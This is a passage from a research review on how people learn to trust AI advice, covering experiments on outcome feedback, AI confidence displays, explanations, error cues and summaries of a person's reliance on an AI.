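On the final question, the adviser argued for the truth about half the time, which makes it possible to measure discrimination.

| Adviser | Switched when the adviser was right | Switched when the adviser was wrong | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 78% | 63% | 0.44 |
| Human | 65% | 33% | 0.83 |

Participants initially answered half of these questions correctly. The rates imply that they ended with about 58% right after talking to the AI and 66% after talking to a person. The AI was more persuasive, but participants may have been better at telling correct advice from incorrect when it came from a person. This difference in discernment was not statistically significant, and because all participants received feedback, the experiment doesn't show whether feedback contributed to it.

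### What perfect and hopeless records can show

Learning whether to trust an assistant is about as easy as it can be when the assistant is always right or always wrong, because one or two outcomes are enough to tell which. By comparison, four correct answers in a row would raise the odds that an assistant is right 90% of the time rather than 70% by a factor of only 2.7. The failure to learn without feedback is more striking because the task was so easy, but the success with feedback is little evidence of how well people would distinguish between two assistants of similar quality.

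The language model also didn't always follow its instructions. In Experiment 3, GPT-4.5 gave up its assigned answer in 8% of conversations, mostly in the fifth, where it was defending a false answer against a student who was confident and correct. Across the experiments, people switched in 8% of disagreements in which the AI conceded, compared with 71% of those in which it didn't. A model that conceded less often would probably have produced more overreliance than the figures above show.

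None of the four experiments paid people for accuracy, and the three that compared feedback with no feedback used students at one US university. People with money at stake might have tried harder to judge how good the assistant was. The adults in Experiment 4 did respond to the AI's record, but that experiment had no group without feedback, so we don't know whether they needed feedback to do so.

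### Feedback compared with explanations

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) paid people for accuracy and gave them an AI with ordinary faults. They ran two experiments with the same design, one with 800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk and one with 711 from Prolific. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, including their ages and how they had rated each other, and estimated the probability that each couple would go on a second date.

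Participants first made estimates for 12 couples on their own. They then saw an AI's estimate for each couple and revised their own. The first two couples were for practice. The AI classified about 79% of new couples correctly and was more accurate than the participants on average. Half of the groups learned after each revision whether the couple had gone on a second date. Some groups also saw an explanation of the AI's estimate, which showed either the factors that most influenced the model's estimates overall or those behind that one.

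Because people made all their first estimates before any feedback, differences between the groups must come from how people revised those estimates. But feedback can change revisions by showing people how good the AI is or by teaching them about speed dating. Someone who moves away from the AI's estimate may have come to trust it less, or may have noticed that couples with shared interests tend to meet again.

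Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The four estimates for explanations ranged from 0.09 to 0.15, and only one was significant. Ahn and colleagues conclude that explanations had no robust effect on trust, but explanations may have had a small effect, since all four estimates were positive and some of the checks on the pooled data were significant. Combining feedback and explanations had no more effect than the sum of their separate effects.

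Ahn and colleagues call the weight of advice "behavioural trust". They chose this measure because it doesn't depend on whether the AI is right, which also means it can't measure calibration.

### Why accuracy rose so little

If the AI was better than its users and feedback made them rely on it more, their estimates should have improved. Whether they did depends on the measure of improvement. This table shows the effect of feedback in standard deviations, with asterisks marking statistically significant results.

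| Measure of accuracy | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, leaving out first estimates within 15 points of the AI's | 0.16 better* | 0.05 better | – |
| Absolute error, leaving out those within 5 points | 0.15 better* | 0.13 better* | 0.14 better* |
| Squared error | 0.07 better | 0.07 worse | No change |
| Ranking couples who met again above those who didn't | 0.27 better* | 0.21 worse | 0.05 better |

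In the main analysis (first row), accuracy rose significantly in only one of the two experiments. Ahn and colleagues originally registered a 5-point cut-off, which gives a clearer improvement. They also registered the ranking measure in the last row as their test of accuracy, but dropped it because it was unstable with ten couples per person.

Squared error deserves more weight than absolute error here because absolute error rewards exaggeration. Suppose that 75% of couples with a certain profile go on a second date. Someone who estimates 75% for each couple will be off by 0.25 for three couples out of four and by 0.75 for the fourth, an average absolute error of 0.375. Estimating 100% lowers that average to 0.25, because the estimate is exactly right for three couples and off by 1 for the fourth. Average squared error is lower for the 75% estimate, at 0.19 against 0.25. People can therefore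 reduce their absolute error by making more extreme estimates, without learning anything about the couples or the AI. Participants' bonuses depended on squared error, which feedback did not improve.

People with feedback became bolder, which Ahn and colleagues measured by how often a revised estimate went past the AI's (a weight above 1) or moved away from it (a weight below 0). If someone first says 40% and the AI says 60%, a final answer of 75% goes past the AI's estimate and a final answer of 30% moves away from it.

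| Revision | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Past the AI's estimate | 8.5% | 21.3% |
| Away from the AI's estimate | 3.2% | 6.6% |

Feedback therefore made revisions more extreme in both directions. This complicates the main result, because every overshoot counts as a weight above 1 and raises the average. Part of the apparent increase in trust in the AI comes from people who used its estimate as a hint about direction and then went past it.

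Ahn and colleagues don't test why this happened, but the form of the feedback is a plausible reason. A couple either goes on a second date or doesn't, so the "correct answer" was always 0% or 100%. A participant who sees the AI say 76%, and then learns that the couple met again, could easily conclude that the AI's estimate was too cautious. If so, the overshooting came from how participants interpreted probabilities, and there might be much less of it in a task with numerical outcomes, such as house prices.

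They argue that higher trust brought so little benefit because overshooting and contradicting the AI both harmed performance. This is convincing for contradiction, but for overshooting it holds only in extreme cases. Error on their fitted curve keeps falling until the weight reaches about 2, which means moving twice as far as the AI suggested. The curve compares revisions that people chose to make, so it doesn't prove that moderate overshooting helps. The squared errors are better evidence of harm, since feedback produced more very good estimates and more very bad ones, and the two cancelled out.

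### After advice has made an answer worse

The AI was more accurate on average, but sometimes a participant's first estimate was closer to the truth. Participants who moved towards the AI's estimate in those cases made their answers worse, and those who received feedback found out straight away.

Ahn and colleagues found that participants with feedback who gave the AI more weight on one couple generally also gave it more weight on the next. When following the AI had backfired, they gave it less weight on the next couple. Neither pattern appeared in the group without feedback, whose members couldn't know whether the AI had helped or hurt them. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that an AI's error lowers trust most when the person has acted on it.

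After the AI had misled them, participants with feedback made larger errors on the next couple, because they relied less on the AI when it was still likely to be the better judge. Part of this increase may have nothing to do with feedback. The group without feedback never saw the bad result, yet showed a weaker version of the same pattern (an estimate of about 0.11, compared with 0.38), which fell just short of significance. The difference between the groups, about 0.27, is therefore a better estimate of feedback's effect than 0.38.

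These results are about a single AI that deserved more trust than people gave it. They don't show whether participants would have learned to abandon a poor one, which Jones and colleagues' experiments address. Ahn and colleagues also didn't vary the number of outcomes, and ten couples may be too few to learn where such a model tends to fail.

### Feedback on one's own ability

Outcome feedback also tells people how accurate they are themselves, which they need to know to judge when the AI is more likely to be right. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports a relevant randomised comparison in which 270 US adults judged people's incomes from short profiles, as Li and colleagues' participants had done. They judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and the confidence it displayed averaged about 80%. Participants working alone were right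 64% of the time. Half of the participants learned after every case whether they, and the AI where it was involved, had been right.

While participants worked with the AI, their confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's confidence, even though their own accuracy didn't change significantly. Most participants were already overconfident and the AI was more confident still, so this made them more overconfident. Feedback weakened the effect. In the last 40 cases, when the AI was no longer available, people without feedback were still closer to its level of confidence than they had been at the start, while for people with feedback the difference was no longer significant. The effect of feedback was small, but it suggests that seeing their own errors helped people judge their own ability independently of the AI.

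This could affect reliance. Among the 90 participants who used the AI as an adviser, those whose confidence matched their accuracy less closely were more likely to stick with a wrong answer when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.34). They were also somewhat less likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong (−0.23), and their final accuracy was lower. *As Confidence Aligns* attributes this to excess self-confidence, which makes people keep their own answers, whether right or wrong. If so, an AI that expresses high confidence can cause underreliance by making its users overconfident.

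## Learning which recommendations to accept

Someone who learns that an AI is right 80% of the time still doesn't know which recommendations to reject. They need a cue, which is something they can see before they decide and that is more common when the AI is wrong. Possible cues include the AI's stated confidence, the type of case, an explanation and the person's own certainty.

Researchers call the full pattern of an AI's successes and failures its error boundary. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) quotes Bansal and colleagues' formal definition of it as a function that takes a case x and the AI's output h(x), and returns "true" if that output is the correct action and "false" if it isn't. Learning the whole function would require knowing almost all the right answers, but people can learn how often the AI is right when a particular cue is present.

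A cue can predict an AI's errors without helping a person decide when to reject its advice. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, rejecting the AI's answer helps only if that answer is less than 50% likely to be right. The table shows three possible cues for 100 such disagreements, of which the AI gets 80 right.

| Cases the cue marks as doubtful | AI right in doubtful cases | AI right in the rest | Best policy | Right answers |
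|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 of 50 (70%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | Always follow the AI | 80 |
| 20 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | Reject the 20 | 84 |
| 20 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 78 of 80 (98%) | Reject the 20 | 96 |

With the cue in the top row, the AI is three times as likely to be wrong in doubtful cases as in other cases, but even someone who knew this perfectly should still follow the AI's advice every time.

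The cue in the middle row is useful but slow to learn. If people disagree with the AI in about a third of cases, as in Berger and colleagues' datasets, only one case in 15 is a doubtful disagreement, so it takes about 150 cases to see ten of them. Even then, about one person in six would be misled because the AI happened to get most of those ten right. Almost nobody would be misled in this way with the cue in the bottom row.

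Berger and colleagues calculate that getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice raises accuracy, whether the AI is more or less accurate than the person. But how readily the person should accept advice overall depends on which of them is more accurate.

### Cues that people miss

People often fail to notice even simple patterns in an AI's errors. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), participants watched videos of blood vessels and judged, with an AI's help, whether any vessel had stalled. Depending on the group, the AI's errors were split evenly between stalled and flowing vessels, mostly on stalled ones or mostly on flowing ones. Afterwards, 72% of participants disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what types of errors the AI made. Of the 33 people whose AI made more errors on one type of vessel, 9 correctly identified that type, and 21 thought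 the AI did equally badly on both.

One reason may be that people don't expect an AI to have separate strengths and weaknesses. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Biswas and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake when they carried their beliefs about the assistant from one task to the next.

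Showing people more information doesn't necessarily give them a usable cue either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of displaying advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With one display, people followed 68% of right recommendations and rejected 44% of wrong ones. With another, they followed 77% and rejected 35%. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, of about 0.31 and 0.38, so people using the second display were mainly more willing to accept advice, right or wrong. Over the whole experiment, 68% of rejections were of right recommendations, compared with the 75% expected if people had rejected advice at random.

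Stated confidence looks like a more promising cue because it comes with each recommendation. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) suggests that it could help people more than a single figure for the AI's overall accuracy. But people would still have to learn from repeated experience what the confidence scores mean, especially if the AI is systematically overconfident.

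### An AI that reports its confidence

In *Learning to Trust*, published in March 2026, Li and Steyvers tested whether people can learn this from feedback. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of moving coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer, rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right or wrong and immediately found out whether they were correct. They did this 50 times and earned a cent for each correct judgment.

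The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so watching the animation was no help. Half of the AI's answers counted as right, so anyone who always trusted or always distrusted it would score about 50%. Only the confidence figure could help participants do better, and someone who knew how to read it could have made 97% of the judgments correctly.

Li and Steyvers randomly assigned participants to four conditions, which differed in how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The typical confidence figures below follow from the distributions they used.

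| Condition | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a general rise or fall in trust can't explain. In the standard condition, their acceptance of right answers rose from 72% early on to 90% by the end, while their acceptance of wrong ones fell from 48% to 18%. These averages give a d′ of about 0.6 at the start and 2.2 at the end. The pooled rates in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets give a d′ of about 0.4.

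There was no group without feedback for comparison, but feedback is still the only plausible cause of most of the improvement. Participants in the standard condition could have improved just by taking the confidence figures more seriously, but those in the reversed condition could learn that high confidence was a bad sign only by seeing the results.

### Trust and sensitivity to confidence

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence, c, into their own estimate, v, of the chance that it is right:

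log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust, and raising it makes every recommendation seem more believable. Sensitivity to confidence, w, is how much the AI's stated confidence affects how believable a recommendation seems. If w is 0, the person ignores the stated confidence, and if w is negative, they find a recommendation less believable when the stated confidence is higher.

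After each outcome, the person adjusts b by the error-correction rule from earlier, and w by the same rule with an extra term:

New w = old w + learning rate × surprise × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The surprise is now the outcome minus v. The extra term is 0 when the AI reports 50% confidence and grows as the reported confidence moves away from 50% in either direction. An error at 50% therefore affects only baseline trust, while an error at 90% also makes the confidence figures seem less informative.

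In the fitted model, participants start with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69. The table shows what a participant with these values would believe before and after a single error, with a learning rate of 0.18 for both b and w.

| AI's stated confidence | Estimated chance it is right, before | After an error at 90% confidence | After an error at 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 76% | 88% |
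| 50% | 65% | 61% | 62% |
| 10% | 29% | 43% | 26% |

After the confident error, the person trusts the AI less when it is sure and more when it is very unsure. A model with a single level of trust would predict that trust falls in both cases. In an experiment that recorded only average reliance, these changes could partly cancel out and look like a failure to learn.

People came to rely much more on the AI's reported confidence in the standard, overconfident and underconfident conditions, where w in the fitted model rose from about 0.5 to 2.8. They also corrected for the AI's bias. Baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. The final averages imply that people would believe the overconfident AI only when it reported at least 66% confidence, and the underconfident one when it reported at least 29%. The best cut-offs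 were about 75% and 25%.

The learning rates also varied with the condition. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust moved faster after an error (a learning rate of 0.46) than after a success (0.29). With the underconfident AI, it moved faster after a success (0.51) than after an error (0.14). Li and Steyvers conclude that people give more weight to the outcomes that reveal most about the AI's bias. A general tendency to react more strongly to machine errors does not easily explain this pattern. However, the model estimates four learning rates per person from 50 yes-or-no judgments, so the individual figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

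### Why reversed confidence is hard

Participants easily learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and by the end they did as well with it as with the standard AI. They found it much harder to correct for reversed confidence. With reversed confidence, they improved by 27 percentage points, slightly more than the 24 points in the standard condition, but they started below chance because they took high confidence as a sign that the advice was right.

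The average also combines people who learned with people who didn't. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they correctly judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers. In the reversed condition 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each other condition. The test is rough, since someone guessing would be counted as a learner about 13% of the time, but chance can't explain such a large difference between conditions.

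Learners ended with an average w of −2.15, meaning they had come to read high confidence as a bad sign and low confidence as a good one. Non-learners ended at about 0. Both groups had started with a positive w, so non-learners seem to have stopped seeing high confidence as a good sign without deciding it was a bad one. When the AI was wrong, learners adjusted their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as non-learners. The two groups adjusted baseline trust at similar rates, so non-learners weren't simply ignoring the feedback.

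An AI is unlikely to be exactly backwards about everything, but its confidence could be misleading in one type of case. Users would then face the same problem on a smaller scale, with a weaker cue than these participants had. The task also left out part of the ordinary decision, because participants had no useful answer of their own to weigh against the AI's.

### Close to the best possible joint accuracy

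People's own judgment matters much more in the experiment in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022). In it, 132 people sorted 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as cat, chair and truck. For 192 of the images, an AI helped by showing all 16 categories and shading the likely ones, with darker shading for greater confidence. Participants also reported their own confidence as low, medium or high, and saw the correct answer after every image.

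Each participant worked with one of three AIs. One was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate. People did better with any of the three than they did alone. With the weakest AI, they also did better than the AI did alone, so they must have been choosing when to use its suggestions.

To find out how much better participants could have done, Tejeda Lemus and colleagues calculated a ceiling by counting an image as correct if either the person or the AI would have classified it correctly alone. To reach it by choosing between the two answers, participants would always have to know which one was right. They came close with all three AIs.

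This may overstate how well they chose. The ceiling assumes that every final answer is either the person's or the AI's, but participants could also combine information. If the AI shaded both "cat" and "dog", with "cat" darker, someone who had seen only a blur might look again and correctly recognise a dog, an answer neither the person nor the AI would have reached alone. Participants also saw the AI's suggestions from the start, so their relative AI reliance can't be calculated without knowing what they would have answered first.

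Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the results were good because people are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they are unsure, because reporting their confidence made them reflect, and because the feedback taught them about the AI. The experiment can't show how much feedback contributed, since everyone received it after every image and the results aren't broken down by trial. People might have done almost as well without it, just by using the AI when they couldn't make out the picture.

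Even a comparison with a group that got no feedback would not show what people had learned. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* proposes giving different groups feedback on the true answer, on the AI's accuracy, or on both the AI's recommendation and the person's own first judgment. This could show whether people learn how reliable the AI is, learn how reliable they are themselves, or keep their initial habits.

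### Comparing studies with and without feedback

Most human-AI teams do much worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. It measured synergy, the team's performance minus that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Synergy averaged −0.23 standard deviations, so on average the better of the two outperformed the team. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference.

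The teams performed well when people were better than the AI (0.46) and poorly when the AI was better (−0.54). Two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues show this contrast.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That would fit the results with noisy photographs, where people could tell how clearly they saw the object. People who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding whether to accept the AI's advice when they disagree with it.

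In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues offer another explanation: most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. A typical experiment had one session of 30 trials, with no practice or outcome feedback. At the rate worked out earlier, 30 trials would include only about two disagreements of the doubtful type. Only 10 of the 74 papers included outcome feedback. None of those 10 varied it, and only three looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time.

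Berger, Burton and colleagues then compared synergy in conditions with and without feedback. The table gives their estimates with 95% intervals. The differences don't exactly match the other columns because the researchers estimated them separately.

| Results included | Synergy without feedback | Synergy with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
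| Only where the AI's advice came with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

Whether feedback made a difference overall is uncertain, because the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if it did as if it didn't. For advice with explanations, the ratio was 21, which is strong evidence of a difference between the two sets of results. For advice without explanations, the data slightly favoured no difference.

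Berger, Burton and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is. This makes sense if people use explanations as cues to whether the AI is right. For example, if the AI rates a hotel review as fake because it contains the word "luxury", a person can learn whether the AI tends to be wrong when it gives such reasons, but only by finding out which reviews were fake.

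The comparison can't establish that feedback caused the higher synergy, because the experiments with and without feedback may have differed in other ways, such as how often people were better than the AI at the task. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, average synergy was 0.46 when people were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. If feedback had no effect, but people were better in 64% of the results with feedback and 30% of those without, average synergy would still be 0.10 with feedback and −0.24 without. The whole difference of 0.34 would come from the choice of tasks.

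To guard against this, Berger, Burton and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adding one of the features that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered. The estimated effect of feedback had the same direction every time. Any one of those features therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but a combination of them might, or something that nobody recorded. For example, researchers who expect people to learn may both give them feedback and choose a task with learnable patterns.

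The finding about explanations rests on only 24 of the 370 results, which came from four of the ten papers, according to a list in the paper's preprint. One of the four was Bansal and colleagues' study, which included the law-school questions and used an AI about as accurate as its users. Synergy is easier to achieve with evenly matched partners than with a much better AI, whether or not people get feedback. Ahn and colleagues, who did randomly assign both feedback and explanations, found no extra effect from combining them.

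People can also achieve higher synergy without getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. If the AI is more accurate than its users, they can raise their synergy score from −0.31 to 0 by always following it. In a choice between two answers, only a score above 0 requires people to judge when to follow the AI, and none of the estimates with feedback was clearly above 0.

However, averaging over a whole session could hide learning, because early trials count as much as later ones. Berger, Burton and colleagues examined three datasets that recorded each trial. People learned to align their answers with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals.

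### The same weight for every case

People can have an informative signal and still fail to use it. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked online participants to forecast demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's forecasts. Participants sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's using the same weight each time, when they should have departed from the algorithm's forecast if they had such information and stayed close to it otherwise. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this naive advice weighting, and it increased participants' prediction error by 20% to 61%.

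Suppose the algorithm always forecasts sales of 100 units and the person always forecasts 140. For half of the products, the person knows about a promotion that the algorithm doesn't account for, and sales are 140. For the other half, the person is just optimistic, and sales are 100.

| Weight of advice | Error with a promotion | Error without one | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.25 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
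| Always 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Always 0.75 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 0 with a promotion, 1 without | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The people in the second and fourth rows have the same average weight of advice, 0.5, so a researcher who looked only at averages would see no difference in how they used the algorithm.

Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced people's prediction error with two interventions other than outcome feedback. Telling people which information the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it worked. Encouraging them to adjust the algorithm's forecast only for what they alone knew, instead of averaging it with their own, reduced error by 34%.

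Whether outcome feedback would have had the same effect depends on how people used it. In the example, someone who tried different constant weights and tracked their average error would find that every weight did equally badly, and might conclude that the algorithm was as accurate as they were. To discover the better policy, they would have to track products with and without a promotion separately, and 20 products would give them only ten of each to learn from.

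## Summaries of how a person has relied on the AI

Few people could keep separate tallies of an algorithm's performance with and without a promotion while also making forecasts. A reliance summary can provide these tallies. It also keeps any single case from counting too much. Someone may remember a serious error for months, but it counts only once in a rate calculated from 200 cases. The summary can also show the person's accuracy next to the AI's.

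### What a summary needs to include

Suppose two radiologists each learn that they wrongly overrode the AI's answers to yes-or-no questions 12 times last month. The first overrode it 15 times and was right only 3 times, so following the AI each time would have given nine more right answers. The second overrode it 60 times and was right 48 times, so following the AI would have given 36 fewer. Although they made the same number of wrong overrides, the first radiologist should override the AI less often and the second should keep overriding it as often as before.

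Rates can mislead too, if they come without the right comparison. This table shows 70 disagreements between another radiologist and the AI.

| What the radiologist did | Cases | Own first answer right | AI's answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 50 | 10 (20%) | 40 (80%) |
| Kept the first answer | 20 | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) |

A useful summary compares the accuracy of the person's own answers with that of the AI's answers in the same cases, with separate figures for when the person followed the AI and when they overrode it. Someone who is told only "You were right 80% of the time when you followed the AI and 60% when you overrode it" might conclude that they should follow it more often. If each question had two possible answers, though, following the AI in the 20 cases where they overrode it would have made them right only 40% of the time. To make the comparison, the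 software has to record the person's answer before showing the AI's. When a question has more than two possible answers, both can be wrong, so the summary has to report each one's accuracy separately.

Even then, 12 correct overrides out of 20 is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%, so this radiologist's overrides could easily be doing harm. With 60 correct out of 100, the interval would still run from 50% to 70%.

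Splitting the record by type of case makes each number less certain, but an overall comparison can mislead. Suppose half of the cases are easy, and the person alone gets 95% of the easy cases and 52% of the hard ones right, while the algorithm gets 70% of both right. The person is more accurate overall, at 73.5%, but the algorithm is more accurate on the hard cases.

| Policy | Easy cases | Hard cases | Overall |
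|---|---|---|---|
| Always use own answer | 95% | 52% | 73.5% |
| Always follow the algorithm | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Own answer if easy, algorithm if hard | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

A summary of "you 73.5%, algorithm 70%" would suggest ignoring the algorithm, which would throw away nine percentage points.

A summary also has to be about the individual, because people differ in how well they override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decide on bail with an algorithm's recommendation (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*). 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. A warning based on the average would be wrong for the other 10%. It might also be wrong in another workplace. Call workers who screen reports of child abuse and neglect appropriately overrode a risk-scoring tool in many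 cases where it had misestimated the risk.

Researchers have mostly tested parts of such a summary, and they have rarely compared people who received one with people who didn't.

### Summaries by level of difficulty

The figures of 95%, 52% and 70% come from experiments with psychology students at the University of New South Wales. In the first two, 55 students classified mammograms as cancerous or normal, and 32 judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. They practised on easy images, seeing the correct answer after each one, and then took a longer test without feedback. In some blocks of the test, an algorithm gave advice on half of the images. The students knew its advice was right 70% of the time.

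Participants were right about 90% of the time on easy images, so they must have rejected much of the algorithm's wrong advice. On hard images with advice, they were right 59% of the time in the mammogram task and 60% in the dot task. Agreeing with the algorithm every time would have made them right 70% of the time. They had the right general policy, but they overrode the algorithm too often on images they could hardly read.

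Experiment 2 tested whether a summary would help. The researchers used only the dot task, and students now had to press a key and wait one second to get the algorithm's advice. They judged six blocks of 80 images, half of them hard. After each block, some students saw the percentages of easy and hard images they had got right and how many times they had asked for advice. A second screen compared these figures with those from earlier blocks. Other students took a break instead. The researchers also varied the training, so that some students practised only on easy images and others on both kinds.

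The 162 students asked for advice mainly on hard images, but not nearly often enough. Those who had practised on hard images asked for advice on 40% of them, compared with 30% for those who had not. Both groups asked on 8% of easy images. Practice on hard images, with feedback, led students to use the algorithm more where it could help, but it didn't make them better at judging the dots.

The summary had no effect on average because two opposite tendencies offset each other. The table shows the share of all images, easy and hard, on which students asked for advice.

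| Training | With summary | Without summary |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard images | 27% | 21% |
| Easy images only | 15% | 24% |

The increase in the first row was not statistically significant, but the fall in the second row was (p = 0.03). The researchers had expected the summary to make people compare themselves with the algorithm. They suggest that students who had never practised on hard images instead used the summary to track their own progress. If so, chance rises in their scores would have encouraged them. Each block had only 40 hard images, so a guessing student's score would move by about 8 points from one block to the next, and the student could take a rise from 50% to 58% as a sign of improvement.

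This summary included how often students had asked for advice, but not how accurate they had been with and without it. On hard images, they were right 67% of the time with advice and 59% without, while on easy images they were right 83% of the time with advice and 95% without. Figures like these might have shown students which kind of image to ask about, although the comparison isn't entirely fair, since they probably asked about the images they found hardest.

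In Experiment 3, all 65 students practised on both kinds of image and received summaries, which now included the algorithm's score. Before the test, about half also received a hint that they could get 70% of the hard images right by using the algorithm selectively for those images. After each block, these students also saw how much better or worse they would have done on the hard images by following that strategy. Everyone could earn a bonus of two Australian dollars for getting at least 80% of easy images right, and three more for scoring above 65% on hard images in two or more blocks.

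| | With hint | Without hint |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for advice on hard images | 56% | 47% |
| Asked for advice on easy images | 17% | 11% |
| Right on hard images | 65% | 63% |
| Right on easy images | 92% | 95% |

None of these differences was clearly more than chance. Averaged over easy and hard images, students with the hint got 78.5% right and those without it got 79%, so worse results on easy images offset any gain on hard ones. The one sign of a benefit was that 19 of 33 students with the hint scored above 65% on hard images in at least four blocks, compared with 9 of 32 without it. But the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data. They think the hint may have saved students from spending early blocks testing the algorithm.

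Everyone in Experiment 3 received a summary, so the summary's effect can't be isolated. Students asked for advice on hard images more often than in Experiment 2, and increasingly often over the six blocks, but the bonus was difficult to earn without advice, which gave them a new reason to ask.

Even students who knew the best strategy did not use the algorithm on 44% of the hard images. Some told the researchers they wanted to compete with it. Others may have disliked the delay, which would have added up to four minutes if they had asked about every hard image. A summary can correct a mistaken belief about whether the person or the algorithm is more accurate, but these students apparently had other reasons for relying on themselves.

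### Correcting people's view of themselves

Many people misjudge their own accuracy. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether a tutorial could correct this. Its 249 participants answered logic questions, each with a short passage and four possible answers. For each question, they answered alone, saw an AI's answer and then made a final choice. They answered six questions, then four, then another six. After each set of six, they estimated how many they had got right.

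For half of the participants, the middle four questions were a tutorial. After each final choice, they saw the correct answer beside their own and the AI's, and if they were wrong, they also saw an explanation of why. The tutorial gave outcome feedback on four cases and no rates, but like a summary, it was meant to show people how good they really were.

Among people who had misjudged their score on the first six questions, the average misjudgement fell from 1.7 questions to 1.1 after the tutorial. How their reliance changed depended on whether they had first underrated or overrated themselves.

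| | Underrated themselves: before | After | Overrated themselves: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| Final answers right after a disagreement | 68% | 44% | 27% | 41% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after a disagreement | 47% | 48% | 31% | 36% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

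The 37 people who had underrated themselves became much less accurate. The 50 who had overrated themselves seemed to improve, but the improvements fell short of the strict significance threshold that He and colleagues had set because they were testing four hypotheses.

People who overrate themselves tend to stick with wrong answers when the AI is right, so correcting their self-image could help. But correcting the self-image of people who underrate themselves can do harm if they also underrate the AI. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time but believes it is 50%, and the AI is right 67% of the time but they believe it is 58%. They follow the AI, which is the better choice. If a tutorial then teaches them their own true accuracy but not the AI's, they will think they are more accurate than the AI and switch to their own less accurate judgment.

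The tutorial could even have made the other error worse. The AI answered four of the six questions correctly in each main set, but only two of the four in the tutorial. A participant who took the tutorial as a fair sample would have concluded that the AI was right half the time. He and colleagues similarly suggest that people who had underrated themselves may have come to feel superior to the AI, or may have developed algorithm aversion after seeing its mistakes. They recommend that tutorials show the strengths as well as the weaknesses of both the person and the AI.

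However, their data don't fit this explanation well. People who feel superior to an AI should keep their own answers more often, but those who had underrated themselves switched just as often as before. Their relative self-reliance fell from 0.72 to 0.30, meaning they gave up many more of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

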